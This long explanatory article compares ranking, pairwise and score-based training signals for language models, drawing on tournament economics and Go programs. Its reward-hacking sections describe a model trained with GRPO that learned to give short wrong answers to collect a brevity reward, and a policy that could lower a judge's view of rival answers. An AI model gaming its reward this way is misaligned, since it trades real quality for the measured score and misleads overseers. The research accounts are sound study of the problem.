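# How AI models trained on rankings and pairwise comparisons allocate effort

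## Scores, rankings and comparisons as training signals

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by rewarding some of its answers over others, which requires some measure of which answers are good. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but nobody has a formula for the quality of most other answers, such as a poem, an explanation or advice about a lease. For these, developers have people look at two answers and pick the better one, which people can do fairly easily. This feedback ranks the answers but doesn't show how much better one is than another.

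Leaving out how bad an answer is affects what a model ends up good at. Training can change a model only so much, and without this information there is little basis for prioritizing prompts where the answers are terrible over those where they are merely second best. If the feedback rewards only beating another answer, a model can gain as much when the other answer gets worse as when its own gets better.

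### One question, three signals

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on this kind of training, has a small example about the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B also names Paris and adds that it has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. Add an answer C, which names Lyon, and suppose that a grader marks out of five. The same opinion can then reach the model in any of these forms:

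| Signal | What the grader hands over | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward (a number for each answer) | B 5, A 4, C 0 | Nothing about the grader's marks |
| Rank-only signal (an order) | B, then A, then C | C is wrong, while A is only short |
| Pairwise signal (one comparison) | B beats A | The size of B's lead, and C altogether |

Scores are cardinal feedback, so they show both which answer is better and by how much. Rankings and comparisons are ordinal, so they leave out the size of the difference. When there are only two answers, a ranking and a comparison are the same thing.

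Some comparisons also record how much better one answer is than the other. Anthropic, for example, collected comparisons for early versions of its model Claude on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better". But according to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on such data first reduces each judgment to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards the size of the preference.

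### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the method clearly.

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to prompts, written by a team of about 40 contractors. This produced a starting policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers for each prompt.

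In the next step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. Since the reward model is only an approximation, a policy that chases its scores far enough will find answers that score well and read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

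reward − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, which is the policy as it was before this step. The log term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving.

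How does a reward model get numbers out of wins and losses? The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Each answer has a score r. If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by one point is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses these probabilities to derive the training rule, which finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

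Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Because contractors compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward model could score every answer to a medical question around 50 and every limerick around −3 and fit the comparisons just as well. Since the comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, OpenAI had to choose a zero point itself, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

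The constant does not affect the trained policy either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method (DPO) for training on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, proves that reward functions differing only by a constant for each prompt have the same best policy under the KL penalty. Every answer to a given prompt receives the same constant, so the constant does not favor one answer over another.

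The gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt do affect training. No annotator ever stated these gaps; they are inferred from how often annotators disagree. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list the necessary assumptions: every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic curve. On those assumptions, a 73% majority for A means a gap of one point. But if everybody prefers A, the formula has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A tiny improvement that every annotator notices then looks the same as an enormous one. In practice, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once, so the size of any particular gap depends on what the reward model has learned from similar answers.

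Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. This is true when the model is used to pick the best of several finished answers, but not in the kind of training just described, where the size of the gap between scores determines how large the update is.

### The update

Most of the algorithms in this field are versions of one equation, the policy gradient, which Lambert writes in roughly this form:

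change in θ ∝ A × ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move them so that answer y becomes more likely. A is the advantage, a single number. If it is positive the update makes the answer more likely, if it is negative less likely, and a larger number means a harder push. Human rankings, win rates and test results all act on the model through A, so asking where a signal directs the training pressure largely comes down to asking which answers get a large A.

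One could use the raw reward as A, but the updates would be very noisy. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the model would usually earn on that prompt. PPO trains another large network to produce the estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) it introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's own run) and compares each reward with the others:

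A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four answers receive rewards of 7, 5, 5 and 3, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 107, 105, 105 and 103 give the same advantages. The arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score therefore cancels here too. *DeepSeekMath* recommends comparing rewards within a group as a good match for reward models trained on comparisons.

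Subtracting the group mean does not by itself turn training into a contest among the samples. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. The group mean also depends on the reward of the answer being evaluated, but he shows that this only shrinks every advantage by a fixed factor. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

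An update depends on the loss function as well as the advantage. *OR Else* (2026) treats the rule that computes the advantage and the loss function that applies it as separate design choices. PPO and GRPO share a loss that "clips" the update, so once the probability of a piece of text has moved by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the loss.

### Where the signal becomes relative

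Comparisons can enter training at several points, and where they enter matters a lot for incentives. People often call all of these cases "relative feedback", which hides the difference.

In RLHF, the comparison enters during data collection, when a contractor sees two answers side by side. The reward model then scores each new answer on its own, so the policy has no opposing answer to beat during training.

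When the reward is a win rate, the comparison happens during scoring. A human or machine judge compares the policy's answer with other answers, and the reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The same answer can therefore earn a higher reward when the competing answers are weaker. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, rates whole models on the same principle. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there.

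GRPO can also use rewards that involve no comparison. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the common case, in which a program awards 1 if the answer matches the reference solution and 0 if it does not. A correct answer earns 1 regardless of how the other answers in its group score. Only the update is relative, because it depends on how far each reward is from the group's mean. In a group of eight, a correct answer's reward is 0.875 above the mean if no other answer is correct, and 0.125 above it if seven are correct.

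A developer can use comparisons at more than one stage of training. For example, people rank responses, a reward model trained on those rankings gives each new response a scalar score, and GRPO then updates the model based on how each score compares with the others in its group.

### Effort allocation

For models, effort allocation means how a training signal divides limited improvement among prompts, features of an answer and competing outputs. The word "effort" comes from the study of human workers, who get tired when they try harder and weigh that against their pay. A model in training does neither, and it need not intend anything. An optimiser changes the model's parameters, and the signal determines which changes it makes.

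A model in training still has limited room to change, limited capacity and limited output length. Clipping and the learning rate limit how far one update can go. The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model, so changing one kind of answer leaves less room to change another. This limit has loosened, as Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning now switch the penalty off. Capacity is limited because the same parameters serve every prompt. OpenAI ran into this with InstructGPT, whose RLHF training made it worse on some public language benchmarks, and mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training to recover the lost performance. DeepSeek capped answers at 1,024 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so tokens used for a polite opening are not available for the calculation.

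The signal divides these scarce things in three ways.

One division is among prompts. A batch contains easy and hard questions, and the advantages determine which of them move the parameters most.

Training also allocates effort among the features of an answer. A reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, and the update favours whichever feature raises that number most reliably. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a model trained for correctness alone correctly answered 4, using 205 tokens. The model trained with both rewards replied "1" in eight tokens. A short reply gets its point practically every time and a correct one only sometimes, so training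 drifted towards short replies. When the researchers gave the brevity point only for correct answers, a larger Qwen model solved 58% of problems within four attempts, against 22% when the two points were simply added. The rewards in these experiments were scalar and only the update was ordinal, so comparisons are not the only cause of this sort of drift.

The last division of effort is between improving the model's own answer and worsening a rival answer. It arises only when the reward depends on the rival answer and training can affect that answer or the judge's opinion of it. Training can worsen a second answer from the same policy, but not a fixed text from another model. If the judge reads both answers together, training can also lower the judge's opinion of the rival answer.

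### Reward hacking

Not every uneven allocation is a fault. To call one a failure, one needs a standard outside the signal, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply one. They distinguish the proxy reward, which training uses, from the true reward, which measures what people want. Write J(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the two rewards put in opposite order:

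J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot receives a proxy reward of 1 for each room it cleans. The robot therefore earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than for cleaning only the kitchen (1), although the owner would prefer the clean kitchen (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth only 2, the proxy would be harmless, because the owner would also prefer the attic and bedroom. Whether the reward can safely ignore the differences in value between rooms depends on how large those differences are.

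Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that when policies can mix actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Nearly every practical reward fails this strict test, but they note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never make the change that lowers the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, under which reward hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy used for comparison.

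The win rate against a fixed opponent fits the definition, as a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose every answer from the opponent is worth 5. One policy writes answers worth 6 nine times out of ten and worth 0 the tenth time, so it wins 90% of its comparisons and its answers average 5.4. Another writes answers worth 10 eight times out of ten and worth 4 the other two, so it wins only 80%, but its answers average 8.8. The judge picked the better answer in every comparison, yet the policy with the lower true reward has the higher win rate.

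## Prize contests among workers: the economic theory of rank rewards

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how hard people would try when firms reward them by rank. When a company promotes one of its vice-presidents to president, the winner's salary might triple overnight, whether the choice was close or obvious. The president's skills haven't tripled in a day, so Lazear and Rosen treat the salary as a prize that makes the vice-presidents work harder while they hope to win it.

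### The model

Two workers each choose an effort e and produce an output q:

q = e + ε

Here ε is luck, which averages zero. The employer sees the output but can't tell how much of it was luck. The worker who produces more receives W₁, and the other receives a smaller prize, W₂. The employer fixes both prizes in advance, so the margin of victory doesn't affect pay. Effort costs a worker C(e), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

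Worker j beats worker k if j's lead in effort is larger than k's lead in luck, that is, if e_j − e_k > ε_k − ε_j. Call the right-hand side the noise difference. If G is its cumulative distribution, worker j can expect

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × G(e_j − e_k) − C(e_j)

A little more effort raises j's chance of winning at the rate g(e_j − e_k), where g is the density of the noise difference. It's worth adding effort until the gain equals the cost:

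(W₁ − W₂) × g(e_j − e_k) = C′(e_j)

Identical workers end up choosing the same effort, so the difference between them is zero:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(e)

Workers choose effort so that the prize gap times the density of the noise difference at a tie equals the marginal cost of effort. Adding the same amount to both prizes leaves effort unchanged and only affects whether anyone wants to enter.

Suppose effort e costs e²/2, so the marginal cost is e, and the prize gap is 10. If the noise difference is normal with a standard deviation of 2, its density at zero is about 0.2, and each worker chooses an effort of about 10 × 0.2 = 2. If one worker has a head start, the formula uses the density at that distance from zero instead.

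| Standard deviation of the noise difference | Head start | Density | Effort on each side | Favourite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.199 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.121 | 1.2 | 84% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.27 | 98% |

Doubling the noise halves the effort, because luck decides more of the contests. A head start of 4 reduces effort far more, and equally for both sides. An extra unit of effort can change the result only in a near tie, and near ties are rare when the favourite is almost certain to win.

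But a contest can have too little noise. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an effort of about 4, which costs each worker 8. An even chance at a gap of 10 is worth only 5, so a worker would do better to stop trying and accept the losing prize. The two workers therefore can't settle on any fixed level of effort. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are workable only when chance plays a significant part.

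### What the employer loses by paying for rank

An employer may lose nothing by rewarding rank instead of output. Suppose each unit of output sells for 2. An employer who pays workers 2 per unit gets an effort of 2 from each, which is efficient because the last unit of effort earns just enough to compensate the worker for it. A gap of about 10 between the winner's and loser's prizes produces the same effort. Lazear and Rosen prove that prizes can match pay per unit in this way whenever workers are identical and don't mind risk, provided that the employer sets the gap correctly. The right gap is the value of a unit of output divided by g(0), the probability density at zero of the difference between two workers' noise. Doubling the noise halves g(0), so the employer has to double the gap.

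Ranking also has advantages. It's often easier to see who did better than to measure what each person produced, and errors that affect both workers equally cancel out. If a supervisor marks everyone harshly, workers paid by their marks lose money, but workers paid by rank don't. Similarly, the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

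The result is weaker when workers differ in ability. If employers can't tell who is strong, weak workers also want to join the firms with the strongest contestants, and in the resulting mixed contests one type generally works too much and the other too little. If everyone's ability is known, a handicap can restore the right incentives. In the last row of the table, a handicap that removed the whole head start would bring both efforts back to 2.0. Lazear and Rosen find that when workers are fairly close in ability, a competitive market would set the handicap at roughly half the gap, so stronger workers would still be more likely to win.

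Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Subjects chose a number to represent effort instead of doing actual work, and a higher number gave them a better chance of the larger prize. Slides by Preuß, Schweda and Worch that share the paper's title list ten experiments, one of them with 25 rounds. The experiments tested, among other things, whether average effort would match the equilibrium and whether effort would vary more in tournaments than under piece rates. Average effort was fairly close to the theory, but behaviour varied a great deal between identical tournaments. This is probably partly because a worker on a piece rate only needs to know the rate, while a contestant also has to guess what the rival will do.

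### Choosing prizes without knowing the noise

Employers need to know g(0) to set the right gap, but they often don't. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2026) considers a designer who has a fixed prize budget and knows only an upper limit on the entropy of the noise, a measure of how spread out it is. Without such a limit, the noise could be so spread out that nobody would have a reason to try. The designer picks the prizes that give the highest effort under the worst noise the limit allows.

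With more than two contestants, near ties can occur at any rank, and a contestant who moves up one place gains the difference between the neighbouring prizes. If the designer knows how the noise is distributed, the best scheme usually awards several equal prizes above a single cutoff rank and nothing below it. This works only if near ties are common at the cutoff. If the designer misjudges where they occur, hardly anyone has a reason to try harder.

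The robust scheme spreads the incentives out. Everyone except the last contestant gets something, and the top prize is always larger than the second:

| Contestants | First prize | Other prizes, as shares of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.6% | 9.4%, 0 |
| 4 | 79.8% | 10.1%, 10.1%, 0 |
| 10 | 43.4% | 12.4% three times, then 6.9%, 4.6%, 4.6%, 2.1%, 1.1%, 0 |

In a very large contest the solution has a simple form. Let z be the share of contestants that someone has beaten. A raise for everyone above the median goes to half the field, while a raise for everyone above the 90th percentile goes to only a tenth of it. The same money therefore buys a step five times as large at the higher cutoff. Spending equally at every cutoff gives a slope of 1/(1 − z), and so a prize of

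w(z) = −log(1 − z)

where the average prize is 1. The median contestant receives about 0.7, and someone at the 99th percentile about 4.6. Spreading incentives evenly still leaves the prizes very unequal.

This can matter much more in larger contests. Drugov and Ryvkin calculate that, with quadratic effort costs, giving everything to the winner could reduce effort by at most 7.2% among three contestants, but by up to 98.9% among ten. These are losses under the worst possible noise, and a designer who knows something about the noise may do better with another scheme. Earlier work had shown that winner-take-all is best for three or four contestants if the noise is symmetric and has a single peak.

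### Sabotage

Only the difference between workers' outputs decides a contest, so reducing a rival's output by one unit helps a worker as much as producing one more. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used this to explain why firms might compress their pay scales. When firms reward workers by comparing them, a smaller pay gap gives workers less reason to harm one another. Lazear argues that some compression is efficient, even though better workers may resent it.

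In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) tested the idea on 336 students in Germany. In the main version, one player acted as the employer and set the prizes, and three others chose their levels of effort and sabotage. Each unit of effort added one to the player's own output. Each unit of sabotage subtracted one from the output of each of the two rivals and cost more than a unit of effort. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds.

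If everyone cares only about money, effort should be 7/24 of the prize gap and sabotage 1/12 of it. At the largest gap, 192, effort should be 56 and sabotage 16. Since two rivals sabotage each player, 32 of the 56 units of effort are wasted.

The students responded to the prize gap in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. Compared with flat pay, the largest gap raised effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8. Most of the extra effort was lost, as average output rose by less than 5 units, which could have been chance. Students also committed some sabotage under flat pay, where it cost them money and gained them nothing, so the prizes can't explain all of it.

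Changes that shouldn't matter in theory also affected behavior. Sabotage averaged 9.5 in the main version, which had neutrally worded instructions. It averaged 7.1 when the instructions used the word "sabotage", and 4.4 in groups that could chat, where employers mostly chose flat pay. The benefit of chatting disappeared in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

Damaging a rival's reputation can work as well as damaging the rival's output. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment in which 160 students spent half an hour addressing and stuffing envelopes in groups of eight. Under the piece rate, they earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the top producer also received $25. A third version kept the bonus but based pay and the choice of winner on the average of the supervisor's and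 the students' assessments. A postal worker separately checked all the envelopes.

| | Envelopes produced | Adjusted for quality | Credited by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament with peer assessment | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Without peer assessment, the bonus raised production slightly, although the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.06). With both the bonus and peer assessment, production fell below the piece-rate level. Peer assessment made no significant difference when there was no bonus, so it doesn't explain the fall on its own.

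Students mainly undercounted the output of people who had produced more than they had. A student could maximise their chance of the bonus by reporting zero for everyone else, but only nine reports gave anyone a zero. The fall in output was a larger loss than the undercounting. Only 60% of students in this version expected their colleagues to count correctly, and when Carpenter and colleagues controlled for that expectation, the fall in output disappeared.

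### Risk and collusion

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers can't choose how much luck is involved. Lazear and Rosen remark that if workers could choose, those who dislike risk would tend to be too cautious. But an underdog has reason to be reckless. Someone 4 units behind wins about 2% of the time when the difference between the two workers' luck has a standard deviation of 2, and about 16% of the time when the standard deviation is 4. A gamble that usually makes the work worse can still be worth taking, since finishing far behind pays the same as losing narrowly. The favourite has the opposite incentive and will avoid a risky method even if it would produce better work on average.

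Evenly matched workers might also prefer more noise. In the first table, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 4 halves each worker's effort and cuts the cost of that effort from 2 to 0.5. Each worker still wins half the time, and the employer still pays the same prizes.

The workers could save even more by agreeing to make no effort. Each would keep an even chance of the prize and save the full cost of 2. But each would also be tempted to cheat. If one worker makes no effort, the other's best reply is an effort of about 1.5, which brings a gain of about 1.6 after costs. The workers therefore need a reason to keep to the agreement, such as repeated contests in which they take turns winning. Harbring and Irlenbusch looked for such turn-taking and found no sign of it, but their players couldn't send messages without the employer reading them.

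Employers can also require a minimum standard of work to win the prize. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, used this approach to pay the human experts who checked questions for a test of language models. Two experts reviewed each question independently, and the one whose review scored higher received a bonus, but only if the score cleared a minimum, so neither would receive it if both were lazy. The organisers also audited 5 to 10% of approved questions and, if a question was flawed, penalised both of its reviewers.

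Jin and colleagues calculate that a bonus will get reviewers to work hard only if it exceeds the cost of working hard divided by the smallest increase in the chance of winning that hard work can bring. This is Lazear and Rosen's condition for someone whose only choice is whether to work hard. If one reviewer is so much better that the other's work never affects the result, no bonus is large enough.

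### From workers to sampled answers

The reviewers in that scheme are people who choose how hard to work, so the theory applies to them directly. It applies much less directly to a model's answers during training. GRPO's arithmetic resembles a tournament's, but its answers all come from one shared policy. An individual answer bears no burden of effort and chooses no strategy, so it can't give up because the contest looks hopeless or collude with the other answers in its group.

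The effort levels in the first table therefore don't predict anything about a model. The density at a tie still matters because it determines how often a small improvement turns a loss into a win. Suppose a judge compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the noise difference again has a standard deviation of 2. If the two are evenly matched, improving the policy's answers by 0.1 raises its win rate by about 2 percentage points. If either is 4 units ahead, the same improvement raises the win rate by only about 0.3 points, so training on the win rate gives the policy a much weaker push to improve.

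## Go programs rewarded only for winning

The rules of Go determine who wins, so no judge is needed. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and at the end each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White moves second and receives a bonus called komi to compensate, usually 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties. The final score gives the margin of victory, but the best-known Go programs learned only from who won.

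### How AlphaGo learned

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a head start. A policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Policy gradient training used this result as the advantage of every move in the game. A win by half a point therefore earned the same reward as a win by fifty points.

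If the policy wins from a position whatever it plays, every move earns +1. Training can't make all the moves more likely, because their probabilities must add up to one, so on average the updates cancel out. Even a move that gives away ten points keeps its probability. The same happens when every move loses. The policy therefore learns only from positions where some moves win more often than others.

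DeepMind also trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. During a match, AlphaGo simulated many continuations, averaged the predicted and simulated results for each move, and played the move it had explored most. None of these steps used the margin of victory. AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games but kept the same reward.

### Two moves that both win 99% of the time

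Suppose a program of this kind is ahead and has two candidate moves. The first leaves it about 12 points ahead with some fighting still to come, and the second leaves it only 2 points ahead with almost nothing undecided. If the final margin is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points after the first move and 0.86 after the second, both moves win 99% of the time. Both therefore have an expected reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

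When two moves are both almost certain to win, the reward doesn't separate them, even if one gives away ten points. Small errors in the estimated win rates, or the policy network's prior preference for one of the moves, will determine which one the program plays. *SAI* (2019) points out that programs like AlphaGo don't play optimally when the win rate is very high or very low, because they then can't distinguish the best moves from worse ones.

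If the estimates were 99.0% and 99.1% instead, the program would give up the ten points to raise its estimated chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. A program may play a slack move because it rates that move slightly safer or because it rates both moves equally likely to win, and it's hard to tell which by watching a game.

### Slack moves

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports the explanation by DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so it takes the path that looks most certain. That may account for the narrow result, but Ke may also have played well. In DeepMind's press release *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017), Hassabis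 called the game "so close".

Players' comments on individual moves are better evidence. In the first game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, the professional An Younggil called AlphaGo's move 80 "slack". But the Go programmer Anders Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was settling anything in that area that could still have made it lose.

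Michael Redmond, another professional, had a similar impression of Master, a 2017 version of AlphaGo. In AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), he says Master seemed to be "closing up shop", as it had done against top human players when it was apparently winning. But he also wonders whether Master had misread a sequence of about 60 moves.

Some moves that lose territory are probably just mistakes. Fan Hui, a professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, later wrote commentaries that DeepMind published. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, he describes a game in which White's move 126 certainly lost territory. He grants that AlphaGo may favor the clearest variations but still calls the move a mistake. The game was close, so White had no secure win to protect. AlphaGo estimated Black's chance of winning at 56% twenty moves earlier and 53% seven moves later.

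Giving up points can also be good play. In the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die at moves 58 and 59, which shocked the commentators. Fan, in *Challenge Match*, found in the data that the estimated win rate had barely changed. The dead stones still helped make AlphaGo's next move work elsewhere on the board. By move 68 the estimate was above 70%.

### Erratic moves in lost positions

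A program that is far behind likewise gains nothing by losing by fewer points. Suppose every sensible move wins 1% of the time, while an empty threat wins 1.1% of the time because the opponent might overlook the refutation. If the opponent answers correctly, the threat loses another five points, but the reward for losing is −1 either way. AlphaGo's search averaged over simulated continuations. Some of these would have included poor replies, which probably made bad threats look better than they were.

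The most famous example is AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators and that AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. According to Hassabis's posts, reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* lists moves 87 and 161 among the bad moves that followed. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and such threats lose points or at least waste future opportunities. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

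The win-only reward can explain the pointless threats, but not the mistake at move 79. AlphaGo had evaluated the position incorrectly, and its estimated chance of winning was still above 50%.

In a handicap game, the weaker player places several stones before the stronger one may reply, so the stronger player starts in a losing position. By convention, the number of stones equals the difference in rank (*Go-Go-Go*, 2026). A speaker in Lantz's *Go Lives* puts a two-stone handicap at about 18 points and says that ordinary professionals given that advantage won only about 10% of their games against the program FineArt. A program that has learned from games between equals would rate such a start as close to lost, although it would win nine games out of ten.

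*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that programs rewarded only for winning play handicap games badly. They can still win these games if they are much stronger than their opponents. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo give three other programs a four-stone handicap, and it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

### Putting the margin back

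Rewarding the score itself would address this problem, but it would also make a program gamble. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of +0.4. Another wins by 50 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +8. A program rewarded for points would choose the second move and lose most of its games. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* rejects the raw score as a reward for this reason.

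Another remedy is to have the program calculate as if the game were closer than it is. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) presents a version of this method, called dynamic komi. When the estimated win rate leaves a chosen range, the program looks for a komi that would bring it back and shifts the one it uses toward that value. This restores the near ties in which a small improvement can change the result. The formula applies about 97% of the adjustment at the start of the game, half around move 162 and 7% by move 280, so that by the end the program is playing for the real result.

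Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, took a more direct approach with his program KataGo, which adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning:

u_win(x) = +1 if x > 0, −1 if x < 0

u_score(x) = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin and b is the width of the board, which is 19 for a full-size board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network currently predicts. It then looks for the move with the highest expected sum of the two terms.

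Here is how the two moves from earlier compare, if KataGo predicts a 12-point lead at the start of the search and c is 0.4:

| | 12-point lead, some fighting left | 2-point lead, nearly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 99% |
| Value under a win-only reward | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance of winning if the program had to give up 5 points | 91% | under 0.1% |
| Value with KataGo's score term | 0.98 | 0.86 |

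The arctangent flattens out in both directions, so with c at 0.4 the score term stays between −0.4 and +0.4. Any win is worth more than 0.6 and any loss less than −0.6, whatever the margin. The limit also keeps the program from taking the gamble in the earlier example. The win term alone gives the safe move 0.8 and the gamble −0.4, and the score term can close that gap of 1.2 by at most 0.8.

If the centre of the curve, x₀, stayed at zero, an extra point at a lead of 40 would count for less than a fifth of what it counts for in an even game. KataGo moves the centre to the expected margin, so the next point is worth about as much in a won game as in a close one. Wu also has KataGo play its training games to the end, whereas AlphaZero's games could stop when one side resigned. One reason he gives is that improving the score can still teach the network something in positions already won or lost.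 However, KataGo spends less computation on these positions and records fewer of them for training.

### What Wu's experiments measured

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu didn't test how the score term affected strength, so its contribution to this gain is unknown.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. When Wu removed these predictions in shorter training runs, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu's explanation is that the predictions help direct corrections to the right part of the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't identify that corner as the cause, but the ownership prediction is wrong there, so the correction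 is made there. This benefit doesn't depend on rewarding the margin of victory, because a program could learn from the score and still choose its moves only to win.

Wu's stated aim for the score term was to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. When KataGo gives a handicap, the score term rewards a move that reduces its deficit from 18 points to 15, even if the move hardly changes its chance of winning against an equal opponent. That should keep the game close enough for KataGo to benefit when a weaker opponent makes mistakes. Training also included some handicap practice. Black received extra moves at the start of 5% of games, up to three on a full-size board, but in nine out of ten of these the komi was adjusted to compensate White, leaving the advantage uncorrected in only about 0.5% of games. Wu reports no handicap matches, so the paper doesn't show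 how much any of this improved KataGo's play when giving handicaps.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). By then its newest networks had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run. Its value network still predicted who would win. Players who use KataGo to review their games now see an estimated lead in points next to the chance of winning. KataGo's creator, David Wu, noted that the Chinese program Golaxy also seemed able to predict scores, but he knew of no publication explaining how it did so.

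### When the margin matters

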